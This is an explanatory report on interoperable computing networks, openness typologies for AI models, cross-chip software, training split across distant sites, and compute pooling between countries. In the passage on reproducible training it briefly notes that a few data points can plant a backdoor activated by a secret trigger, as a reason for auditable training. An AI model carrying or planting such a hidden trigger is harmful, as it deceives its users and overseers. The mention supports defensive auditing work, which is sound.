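# Interoperable computing networks and cross-border open-source AI as goals of AI governance

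## The two goals and the terms needed to follow them

Interoperable computing and open-source AI are two goals that governments have written into their international AI policies since 2024. Interoperable computing means that separately owned data centres, chips and software work together across borders, so that a laboratory in one country can run its work on machines in another. Official documents commonly use "open-source AI" loosely, to mean models that people in any country can download, run and change. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, includes both goals. UN member states had agreed to versions of both ten months earlier in the *Global Digital Compact*, and the United States backs open models for its own reasons. Export controls are an obstacle to both goals. These laws ban the transfer of a good, software or technology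 abroad or require a licence for it.

### Compute, weights and access

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres full of accelerators, chips built to do the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for computer graphics; Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. A language model works by doing a huge number of multiplications and additions. Many of these don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

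The model's weights are numbers that set how strongly each of its simple units acts on the next. They start out more or less random. A training program gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage, pre-training, as repeating this process with billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run (FLOP, for floating-point operations), and lawmakers often use it as a legal threshold. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour, and it needs far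 less compute.

Running a trained model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chips run the calculation once for each piece of the answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a service with millions of users needs many accelerators, and newer "reasoning" models use more computation on every question because they write out intermediate steps first. A country that never trains its own model therefore still needs compute to run one, whether its own or someone else's.

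All this produces a file of weights. Open-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, has 1.61 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A model a thousand times larger would take up about three terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks. Anyone with the file and enough accelerators can run the model and fine-tune it.

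The alternative is API access. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can charge, keep logs, refuse a request or cut off a whole country. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even from closed models.

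### Degrees of openness

People use "open" for models that have very little in common. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding typology with four degrees of openness, based on what a developer releases and under which licence (G7, 2026). API access falls below the lowest degree. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "fully auditable" degree, which would rank above all four.

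| Degree | What outsiders receive | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Answers over the internet | Weights, code and data |
| Weights available | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use | Training code and data; freedom to use the model for anything |
| Open weights | The same, under an open-source licence | Training code and data |
| Open source AI | Training code too, with the training data or a detailed account of it | Any data the developer cannot share |
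| Open source AI with open data | All the training data too | Proof that this data and code produced these weights |
| Fully auditable | Intermediate versions of the model and tools to replay any training step exactly | Nothing in the pre-training run |

An "open-weight model" usually means any model whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds other components. The finer labels are less settled. A table in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies Meta's LLaMA-2 as open weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS one step lower, as "partially open". The G7's criteria would reverse that order, because GPT-OSS has a standard open-source licence while Meta's licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. The G7 ministers acknowledge that the meaning of these terms "remains contested", and they ask anyone who describes a model as open to state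 which components are available and with what restrictions.

The strictest widely known definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that has long decided which software licences count as open source. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, released in October 2024, the terms of an open-source AI system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can make little use of these freedoms without access to the system's components, so the developer must also release the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

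The last requirement is the disputed one because it accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself. It allows this because a model trained partly on medical records or copyrighted text could never qualify if the developer had to publish everything. But this means outsiders can't inspect the data, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that some of the preferences a developer builds into a model are hard to detect until somebody examines that particular domain. InfoQ (2024) reported that the definition also prescribes no specific licensing mechanism for data and parameters, where copyright law is still unsettled.

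Even full publication doesn't prove how a model was trained, because computers round after nearly every operation and the order of operations affects the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Accelerators split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. The same training program run on the same data therefore produces slightly different weights on different chips, and an auditor who sees a mismatch can't tell rounding from tampering. This matters because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger.

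Gensyn's researchers fixed the order of every sum, the handling of numbers very close to zero, and the stream of random draws, so that Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors return identical bits. Anyone can take one of the saved versions of Open-1B, published for every hundredth training step, replay a step on a home computer and compare the results. Replaying the whole run that way is infeasible, so the designers divide the audit among many people who each certify a few steps. Fixing the order slows the computation somewhat, and the model is tiny by current standards. Full auditing is possible, but it is unclear whether a leading developer would ever pay for it.

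### Three meanings of interoperability

Policy documents use "interoperability" for three things, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

To exchange jobs and data, machines have to use the same technology standards for software, hardware and platforms, according to the Policy Network on AI's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024). A federated computing network is a more ambitious version of this, in which separately owned data centres accept each other's users and jobs under common rules. A researcher at a university in Nairobi could log in with the university's credentials, send a training job to a centre in Europe and get the results back without rewriting the job for that centre.

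Software can be written to run on different makers' chips. Otherwise, a network may accept a job from abroad and still be unable to run it, because the program was written for one company's accelerators and the centre owns another's. Open-1B requires bit-identical results, which is much stricter than most users need. They want the program to run at a decent speed and give about the same answers. Gensyn's work still illustrates the compromises compatibility requires. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, so Donaghy and colleagues made every other chip do the same. They describe deliberately adopting the behaviour of the least capable machine as the general pattern.

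Countries can recognise each other's rules without connecting any technical systems. The aim is for a safety test or audit done under one country's law to count in another, so that a company doesn't have to repeat it everywhere. In *Thematic discussion 3* of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026), the facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared this to travel adapters, which let laptops work while countries keep their different plugs and voltages. The Costa Rican co-chair proposed starting with shared terms, comparable risk classes and common incident reports, then building towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification.

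Translating one set of legal rules into another is harder than adapting a plug. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys told the same meeting that his firm had tried to map one set of rules onto another with an AI model, and failed. "Transparency" has a similar intent in the international ISO standards and in the EU's AI Act, but by his account the ISO standards require a model whose outputs a developer can explain, while the Act requires evidence such as system logs. A Japanese official, Yoichi Iida, was more hopeful. His government had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from Southeast Asia and found many more commonalities than gaps. Ahmed and Iida could both be right if frameworks often agree on principles but less often on what a company must file. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues,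 2025) cites an estimate from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that interoperable frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 per cent a year, though such a wide range is better evidence of an increase than of its size.

### What the governments have endorsed

All three meanings appear in China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference. Four of its thirteen points concern sharing.

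Point 4, on infrastructure, calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power" (compute for AI). It also calls for interoperable AI and digital infrastructure and a "unified computing power standard system", and includes a promise to support countries of the Global South in developing AI suited to their own conditions. The text doesn't make clear whether a unified standard means common units for measuring and trading compute, common technical interfaces, or both.

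Point 5, on open source, calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms to host them, safety guidelines for them, and better compatibility between "upstream and downstream products", which would include chips and the software that runs on them. Its two examples of what to share are technical documentation and API documentation. The plan never mentions model weights, so a company could do part of what the point calls for by publishing its API documentation without releasing its model.

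The same point ends with a call for the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not define "non-sensitive" or say who decides what it covers, so in practice each government decides. This exception is large because a model good enough to be worth sharing may well be good enough for some ministry to consider it sensitive. China has since drafted an export list that is relevant to AI models.

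Point 8, on standards, supports dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for three international ones: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Point 12, on help for poorer countries, encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure together, set up joint laboratories, train people, assemble datasets and create "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". These platforms are a form of interoperability between rules.

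The plan is not binding. It mostly uses the phrase "we need to", and sometimes "support" or "encourage". It sets no quantity of compute to share, no number of models to release, no budget, and no deadline of its own. It also gives no organisation the job of checking progress, so nobody could show that China, or any other country, had failed to carry it out. A year after the plan, an intergovernmental body called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded in Shanghai.

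The *Global Digital Compact*, an annex to the Pact for the Future that UN member states adopted in September 2024, treats openness as a matter of development. It classes open AI models as digital public goods, alongside open-source software and open data, provided that they respect privacy and other laws and "do no harm". Governments commit to developing and maintaining such models by 2030, to promoting open standards, and to widening access to compute and open training data, especially for developing countries. They also commit to making their approaches to governing AI more compatible. Unlike the Chinese text, the Compact sets a date, but it gives no measure of progress on models or compute. It does set a numerical target elsewhere, for a 50 per cent increase in the data available for monitoring the UN's development goals. Each country carries out the Compact in line with its own policies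 and priorities.

The US plan of 23 July 2025 reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of national advantage. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, as archived by AGORA (2025), lists practical benefits of open models: start-ups avoid dependence on a single provider, businesses and governments can use AI on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics can run proper experiments. It also says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America should have leading ones "founded on American values". The government lets developers decide whether to release a model, and promises a supportive environment, including easier access to compute for start-ups and academics. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), classes the whole document as non-binding policy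 goals. The support for open models surprised some observers because, as Semafor reported in *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shares.

The plan addresses that worry separately. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" under its first pillar and "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement" under its third. The export control section refers to "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute and proposes location checks on the chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern.

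Sharing computing power and models widens access, which export controls exist to limit. A computing network that accepts foreign users may let someone rent time on a chip that the law forbids them to buy. Releasing a model's weights gives the result of a training run to people who could never have obtained the accelerators to carry it out. The Open Source Initiative's first freedom, use without asking permission, is also hard to reconcile with a licensing system, which requires permission. The owner of a shared data centre can at least turn some users away, but nobody can control who uses downloadable weights for long, since anyone who has the file can pass it on.

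## How computers in different countries can work as one network

A researcher in Nairobi who sends a training job to a European data centre depends on several agreements between organisations that run their computers in different ways. The centre has to trust that she is who she says she is. A person or program has to choose a machine for the job. Her data and software have to reach that machine, the software has to run on its chips, and afterwards someone has to measure what she used and charge for it. Separately, the centre's funding rules have to allow a Kenyan university to use its machines.

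### One job from login to invoice

In a federated system, the centre sends her to her own university's login page, and the university returns a signed message confirming who she is, so she doesn't need a separate password for every centre. Two standards, SAML and OpenID Connect, define the format of that message. Supercomputers complicate this because most users reach them through SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant machine, and each site traditionally stores a key file for every user. The operators of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, describe a European solution that ties SSH to a shared login service called MyAccessID and uses certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular user, so a site can admit a visitor whose key it has never stored. The login fails if her university does not belong to the federation or checked her identity less strictly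 than the centre requires.

Once she has logged in, her project still needs an allocation, which is a budget of hours on particular machines, and a scheduler has to find room for the job. Within one centre, a program such as Slurm routinely holds jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough machines are free. Across centres, a broker has to compare queues, prices and chips that it does not control. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told China Daily (2026) that operators need to assign tasks according to their urgency, budget and required chips. Common formats for describing a job date back to the grid-computing projects of the 2000s, but centres still mostly require a script written for their own scheduler, with their own queue names and time limits. The broker's information also goes out of date, because a machine that was idle an hour ago may have a day's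 queue by the time the job arrives.

Moving ten terabytes of training text and images takes a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second and most of a day at 1 gigabit per second. Privacy law may stop some of the data from leaving the country. Sites usually share software in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. The Open Container Initiative, an industry standards body, maintains a container format that different sites can open. However, a container does not make a program built for one maker's chips run on another's.

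Metering is difficult because many centres charge by the hour of chip time, and an hour on one chip is worth more than an hour on another. Nvidia's H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but moves data to and from memory only about 1.6 times as fast. An H100 hour is therefore worth about three A100 hours to a user whose program is limited by arithmetic, but only about 1.6 to a user whose program is limited by memory. A network with a single price list will overcharge some users whatever rate it picks. If the "unified computing power standard system" in China's 2025 action plan means a unit for trading compute, its designers will have to deal with this problem.

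### The networks that exist

Europe has the clearest working example that crosses borders. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened its federation platform on 15 April 2026, about a month later than planned. EuroHPC has bought twelve supercomputers, and according to its *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026), users can now reach several of them through one access point with one login. So far the platform serves only new projects. Later releases should add quantum computers and EuroHPC's AI Factories (centres that support companies and researchers working on AI).

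The programme of the ISC supercomputing conference lists the platform's features: single sign-on, management of allocations across systems, a shared software catalogue, data transfer and automated workflows. Finland's IT Center for Science, CSC, which leads the development, adds access through a web browser for people who don't want to type commands. The conference's list does not include automatic choice of a machine. Lanzanova (2026), who works at CSC, told a British conference in February that the platform does not change the services that individual systems offer. That was probably the only way to get the centres to agree, since none had to rebuild anything. It also means users still have to learn how the machines differ, and a job that fits one may need rewriting for another.

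European public machines can run very large computing jobs. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes pre-training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public infrastructure. The model is a mixture of experts, so only part of it processes each piece of text. People had previously considered pre-training at this scale on such infrastructure infeasible, partly because of bottlenecks in the connections between chips.

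China's network is much bigger but lies inside one country. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) reports that the industry ministry's plan of May 2025 aimed to make public computing power easy to use, whoever provides it and whatever technology it runs on. The plan set 2026 as the date for clear standards, identifiers and rules for linking systems. By the end of March 2026, the country had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity (CGTN, 2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and the total is on paper about the 16-bit speed of 1.9 million H100s. A national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops of this capacity, or about 72 per cent.

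That percentage measures connected capacity, not the share of work that the platform sends from one centre to another. According to an account from the Digital China Summit (2026), computing tasks in Hubei province sometimes went to machines hundreds of kilometres away, and users had to accept the delay. China Mobile's Hubei branch responded by building or planning 27 municipal data centres and 42 smaller nodes, so that urgent work could stay close to its users. *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, expects market forces to play the decisive role in the national network, in which case prices will partly determine how tasks are scheduled.

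Some of the Chinese standards are still drafts. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes twelve of the standards in *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards*. They cover monitoring and dispatch, network transmission, security and low-carbon operation, and one sets out how to evaluate a computing node. They build on a 2023 policy to coordinate computing across China's regions. According to the CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, a platform for testing and verifying the network is already operating.

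International standards are more general. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) approved a framework for computing power networks, Recommendation Y.2501, in 2021. Under this framework, nodes advertise their computing capacity, somewhat as internet routers advertise routes, and the network uses this information to match a task with both a machine and a path to it. The framework separates the computing resources, the control functions that spread information about them, the services that users see, and the management of the whole system. Countries follow ITU recommendations voluntarily. The framework gives engineers a shared vocabulary, but two data centres could both follow it and still use incompatible job descriptions, login systems or units of account.

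### Why code for one chip runs badly on another

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source framework in which a single line of code can multiply two tables of numbers. PyTorch passes that line to a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. The fast way to do the multiplication depends on the chip. A chip can easily spend more time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory than multiplying them, so a good kernel cuts the tables into tiles that just fit into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The size of this memory varies between chips, so a tile that fits on one may be too big for another.

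The arithmetic units also differ. Nvidia's chips run their parallel lanes in groups of 32, AMD's data-centre chips run them in groups of 64, and Google's TPUs pass numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers. A kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of a 64-lane group idle, and can give wrong answers if the lanes exchange values.

Nvidia and its users have written and tuned kernels for its CUDA programming platform since 2007. AMD and Huawei have their own platforms, and each needs its own kernels. The libraries that move data between chips have the same problem, because Nvidia's is designed for Nvidia chips at both ends. These differences matter much more in a network where the next free machine may belong to anyone than they do to somebody who always uses the same centre. The core node of China's national supercomputing network, in Zhengzhou, has 60,000 domestically made accelerators,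 according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). A program tuned for Nvidia chips would need new kernels to use them well. Export controls increase the variety of chips, since countries that can't buy from one maker turn to another.

Triton is the best-known open attempt to solve this. It is a programming language and compiler whose first full version OpenAI released in 2021. The programmer describes what should happen to a whole block of numbers, and the compiler works out how to divide the block among lanes and when to fetch data from memory. A chip maker can then add a "back end", the part of the compiler that produces instructions for its own hardware. OpenAI reported that a 16-bit matrix multiplication written in under 25 lines of Triton matched the speed of Nvidia's own library. Matching CUDA's speed across a whole model has been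 harder. In 2024 engineers at IBM and Meta replaced every kernel in two language models of eight billion weights with Triton versions. The models generated text at 76 to 78 per cent of the speed of the CUDA versions on an H100, and at 62 to 82 per cent on an A100. Both chips are made by Nvidia, whose hardware Triton was first designed for, so these figures show how much speed a general language loses there but not how the same program would perform on a rival's chip.

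FlagOS, led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, extends the approach to Chinese accelerators. It combines a compiler with back ends for several makers' chips, a library of common AI operations written in Triton, and a communication library that passes data between chips of different brands. With such a stack, developers can write an operation once, but someone still has to build and tune a back end for each chip. The useful measurement for a shared network would be how fast a complete model runs on each chip, as a fraction of its speed with the chip maker's own software. Good results on single operations can mislead, because one slow operation or data link can slow the whole model.

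### Which jobs tolerate distance

Running a finished model from far away is easy. A thousand-word question and its answer each take up a few kilobytes. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, so 10,000 kilometres of cable adds a twentieth of a second each way, much less than the model needs to write a long answer. Distance matters even less for separate batch jobs. The user uploads the data once, the job runs for hours or days inside one building, and the results come back. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a Chinese working group on data infrastructure standards, told China Daily that remote surgery is like an ambulance in an emergency lane, while large-model training is like delivery trucks that can wait.

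He meant sending the whole training job to one distant centre. Splitting a single training run between centres is much harder, because they have to exchange data constantly. In ordinary training, many copies of the model work on different examples at the same time. Each copy calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would improve its answers. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. They do this at every step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

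The gradients of a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending them over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 16 seconds. If the calculation in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips sit idle for more than 60 per cent of the time, unless the software can send and compute at the same time. Home connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way at 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

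### Training one model at several sites

One way around the problem is to build a better link. WhiteFibre joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart with twelve strands of dedicated fibre and presents them to customers as a single cluster, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Microsoft has built a larger dedicated network for its Fairwater data centres so that it can move work between sites as needed, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, speaks of "a network of sites supporting that one job".

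NVIDIA reports training a model of 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre in Chicago, then splitting the same number between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The split system kept over 96 per cent of the original speed, although a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The software first adds up gradients within each site, so that each chip holds the total for one slice of the model. Each chip then swaps only its slice with its counterpart at the other site, and the chips share the result locally. The software also cuts the messages into chunks and sends them while the calculation continues. NVIDIA does not give the capacity of the link. At two bytes per gradient, one exchange would take 54 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, so the real capacity was probably several times higher. Few countries could simply lease such a link from a neighbour.

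Sites can instead communicate less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the method behind most current work, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Every site starts from the same weights, trains alone for several hundred steps, and then shares how far each weight has moved. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites end up at 0.90 and 0.94, it has moved down by an average of 0.08, and plain averaging would set the new weight to 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats the average movement as a kind of gradient and adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces noticeably better models. In the example with 100 billion weights, an exchange every 500 steps cuts the average communication time from 16 seconds to 0.03 seconds a step.

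The data behind that average is sent in one burst, with the link idle for 499 steps and then carrying 200 gigabytes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. With 25 fragments, the link in the example would carry 8 gigabytes every 20 steps, which takes 0.64 seconds and can happen while training continues.

Sites can also send less data by using fewer bits for each number. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and found that about 5 bits per value were enough on a small task. Using 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates the fibre could carry, which would cut the 16-second exchange to about 5 seconds. However, each group of 32 values shares a scale, and an error rate of one in a million in the bits encoding that scale was enough to ruin a language-model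 run, while errors in the other bits did little harm. Rounding errors also built up on the small task when every site applied its own rounded copy of an update. With 4-bit values, the loss was 86 per cent worse after 640 rounds. This did not happen when the central hub applied the same rounded numbers as the sites. The language models in these tests were small and mostly far from fully trained, so the 5-bit figure may not apply to large ones.

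DiLoCo still had every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for late ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. They simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight separate groups, 88 per cent of their time went into useful training. A conventional system that drops the broken part and carries on managed 58 per cent. This is a fairer comparison than the 27 per cent in Google's announcement, which is the figure for a conventional system that stops completely at every failure.

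The same loose connection helps when sites have incompatible chips, because each site can run software tuned for its own hardware and exchange only weights. The team mixed two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest group trailed the fastest by 18 per cent, and the researchers then added further delays on purpose. The system kept every group busy and roughly matched the test scores of a version that waited for all of them. Without the short grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7. All the chips came from one maker, so mixing brands would be a stricter test.

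Google has also done this between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, speeds a university can get, and training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the ordinary internet, which trained a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join without approval, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using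 2 bits for each change's value and 12 for its position. This took 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. Participants kept the changes they had not sent and added them to later rounds.

Open participation requires some defence against cheating. A validator program tested how much each submitted update improved the model on small samples of data. If an update helped more on random data than on the data assigned to that participant, the validator lowered its score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work.

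The Covenant paper gives link speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which many offices could get, but these speeds don't fit its other numbers. At that compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take around ten minutes. The 70 seconds would fit a connection about eight times faster. The run was still a large advance on INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a model of 10 billion weights, but "commodity internet" may understate the connection speed it needed.

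| Run | Weights | Sites | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | Two US data centres, 1,000 km apart | Under 4 per cent of speed |
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions | No separate figure for speed lost |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time over the internet | 5.5 per cent of time spent communicating |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines over the internet | About 18 per cent of time spent communicating |

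Splitting training across sites loses time on the network, and the combined model may also learn less from the same work, because sites that train separately for hundreds of steps change the model in slightly different ways. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no difference on benchmarks with eight groups (69.8 against 70.1 on text tasks for a model of 5 billion weights). Both may be right, since a moderate cut in compute can change benchmark averages very little. The loss looks acceptable for a handful of countries pooling a few large centres, but it could be severe for thousands of small contributors.

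Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model, and did slightly worse on several other tests. Meta used nearly twice as much data, and a different kind of data, so the comparison doesn't show how the distance between computers affected performance. Despite its 40 billion weights, Consilience, another model trained over the internet, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25.

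### Rules that assume one large site

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI assume that training needs enormous buildings full of chips, as it has so far. Governments can find such buildings through their electricity use, construction permits or chip purchases, and then inspect them. Training over distance weakens that assumption in two ways, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as separate developments. Large companies combine several of their own clusters, and communities train models over the internet with nobody in central control.

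By mid-2025, large companies had trained several leading models across more than one data centre each, according to the same paper. A rule that applies only to single buildings above a certain size could miss a training run split between several smaller ones, possibly in different countries. A rule based on total training compute would still cover that run, but regulators in each country would have to share what they know so that someone could add up the parts. The run's owner would still be easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that uses 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites, and predicts that developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

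Training over the internet is harder to supervise and, for now, much smaller in scale. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and a participant could join with eight GPUs, too few for an inspector looking for giant data centres to notice. The whole run used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading models. The gap would close in five or six years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather as much hardware as the richest firms in the world. It is more immediately concerned that developers could train ever larger models below the frontier without any large site for a regulator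 to inspect.

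## Why countries pool computing power, and who may use it

The governments that paid for the machines in a computing network decide who may use them, so a researcher in Nairobi can be refused access even if the network has a shared login. These decisions matter to most countries because few have enough accelerators of their own.

### How unevenly countries share the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*, updated November 2026). All other countries together have the remaining 18 per cent.

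These shares come mainly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that companies in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so researchers can trace where the chips go from there. The gap is growing, as the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

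Customs records miss chips that smugglers declare as something else or route through a third country. Epoch AI looks for such cases by comparing the records of both trading partners. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's true share of computing power is quite uncertain, but uncounted smuggled chips could not explain the whole American lead.

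Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* dataset records where the owner has its headquarters, so an American company's data centre in Kenya would count as American in that dataset but as Kenyan in the customs data.

Many countries have no public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found such regions in 39 countries, only 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China and the United States had 49 GPU regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to running finished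 models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. It leaves out university and government machines, so some Compute Desert countries may have a small cluster.

Most governments can't close this gap by spending more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. The largest sites are also concentrated in a few countries. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the biggest AI data centres, built or under construction, are in China.

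### What a pool saves

A country that builds its own computing centre needs spare capacity for its busiest weeks. Suppose its researchers use 400 chips on an average day, with a standard deviation of 200 (a measure of how far demand typically strays from the average). If demand follows a bell curve, 800 chips, which is the average plus two standard deviations, will be enough about 98 per cent of the time, but half of them will be idle on an average day.

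In general, a country with mean demand *m* and standard deviation *s* needs *m* + 2*s* chips, so *n* such countries building separately need *n*(*m* + 2*s*). If they share their machines, the means add up to *nm*, but the fluctuations partly cancel because one country may be busy while another is quiet. When the countries' demands are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to *ns*², so the standard deviation of the total is *s*√*n*. The pool therefore needs *nm* + 2*s*√*n* chips.

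For nine countries with the numbers above:

- Separate centres need 9 × (400 + 2 × 200) = 7,200 chips.
- A pool needs 9 × 400 + 2 × 200 × 3 = 4,800 chips.

Pooling cuts the number of chips needed by a third and raises their average use from 50 to 75 per cent. With separate centres, at least one of the nine countries is short of chips about 19 per cent of the time. The pool runs short about 2 per cent of the time, though a shortage then affects all nine.

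Pooling saves chips only if the countries' peaks fall at different times. If all nine countries are busiest in the same week, the standard deviations add up to *ns*, and the pool needs *nm* + 2*ns*, which is 7,200 chips again. If the correlation between any two countries' demand is 0.5, the pool needs about 6,280 chips, a saving of only 13 per cent. It is too optimistic to assume that demand is fully independent, because AI researchers everywhere work towards the same conference deadlines and rush to try the same new methods. Pooling should save more on chatbots and other services that people use during the day if the members are in distant time zones, but a pool confined to Europe would gain little from this.

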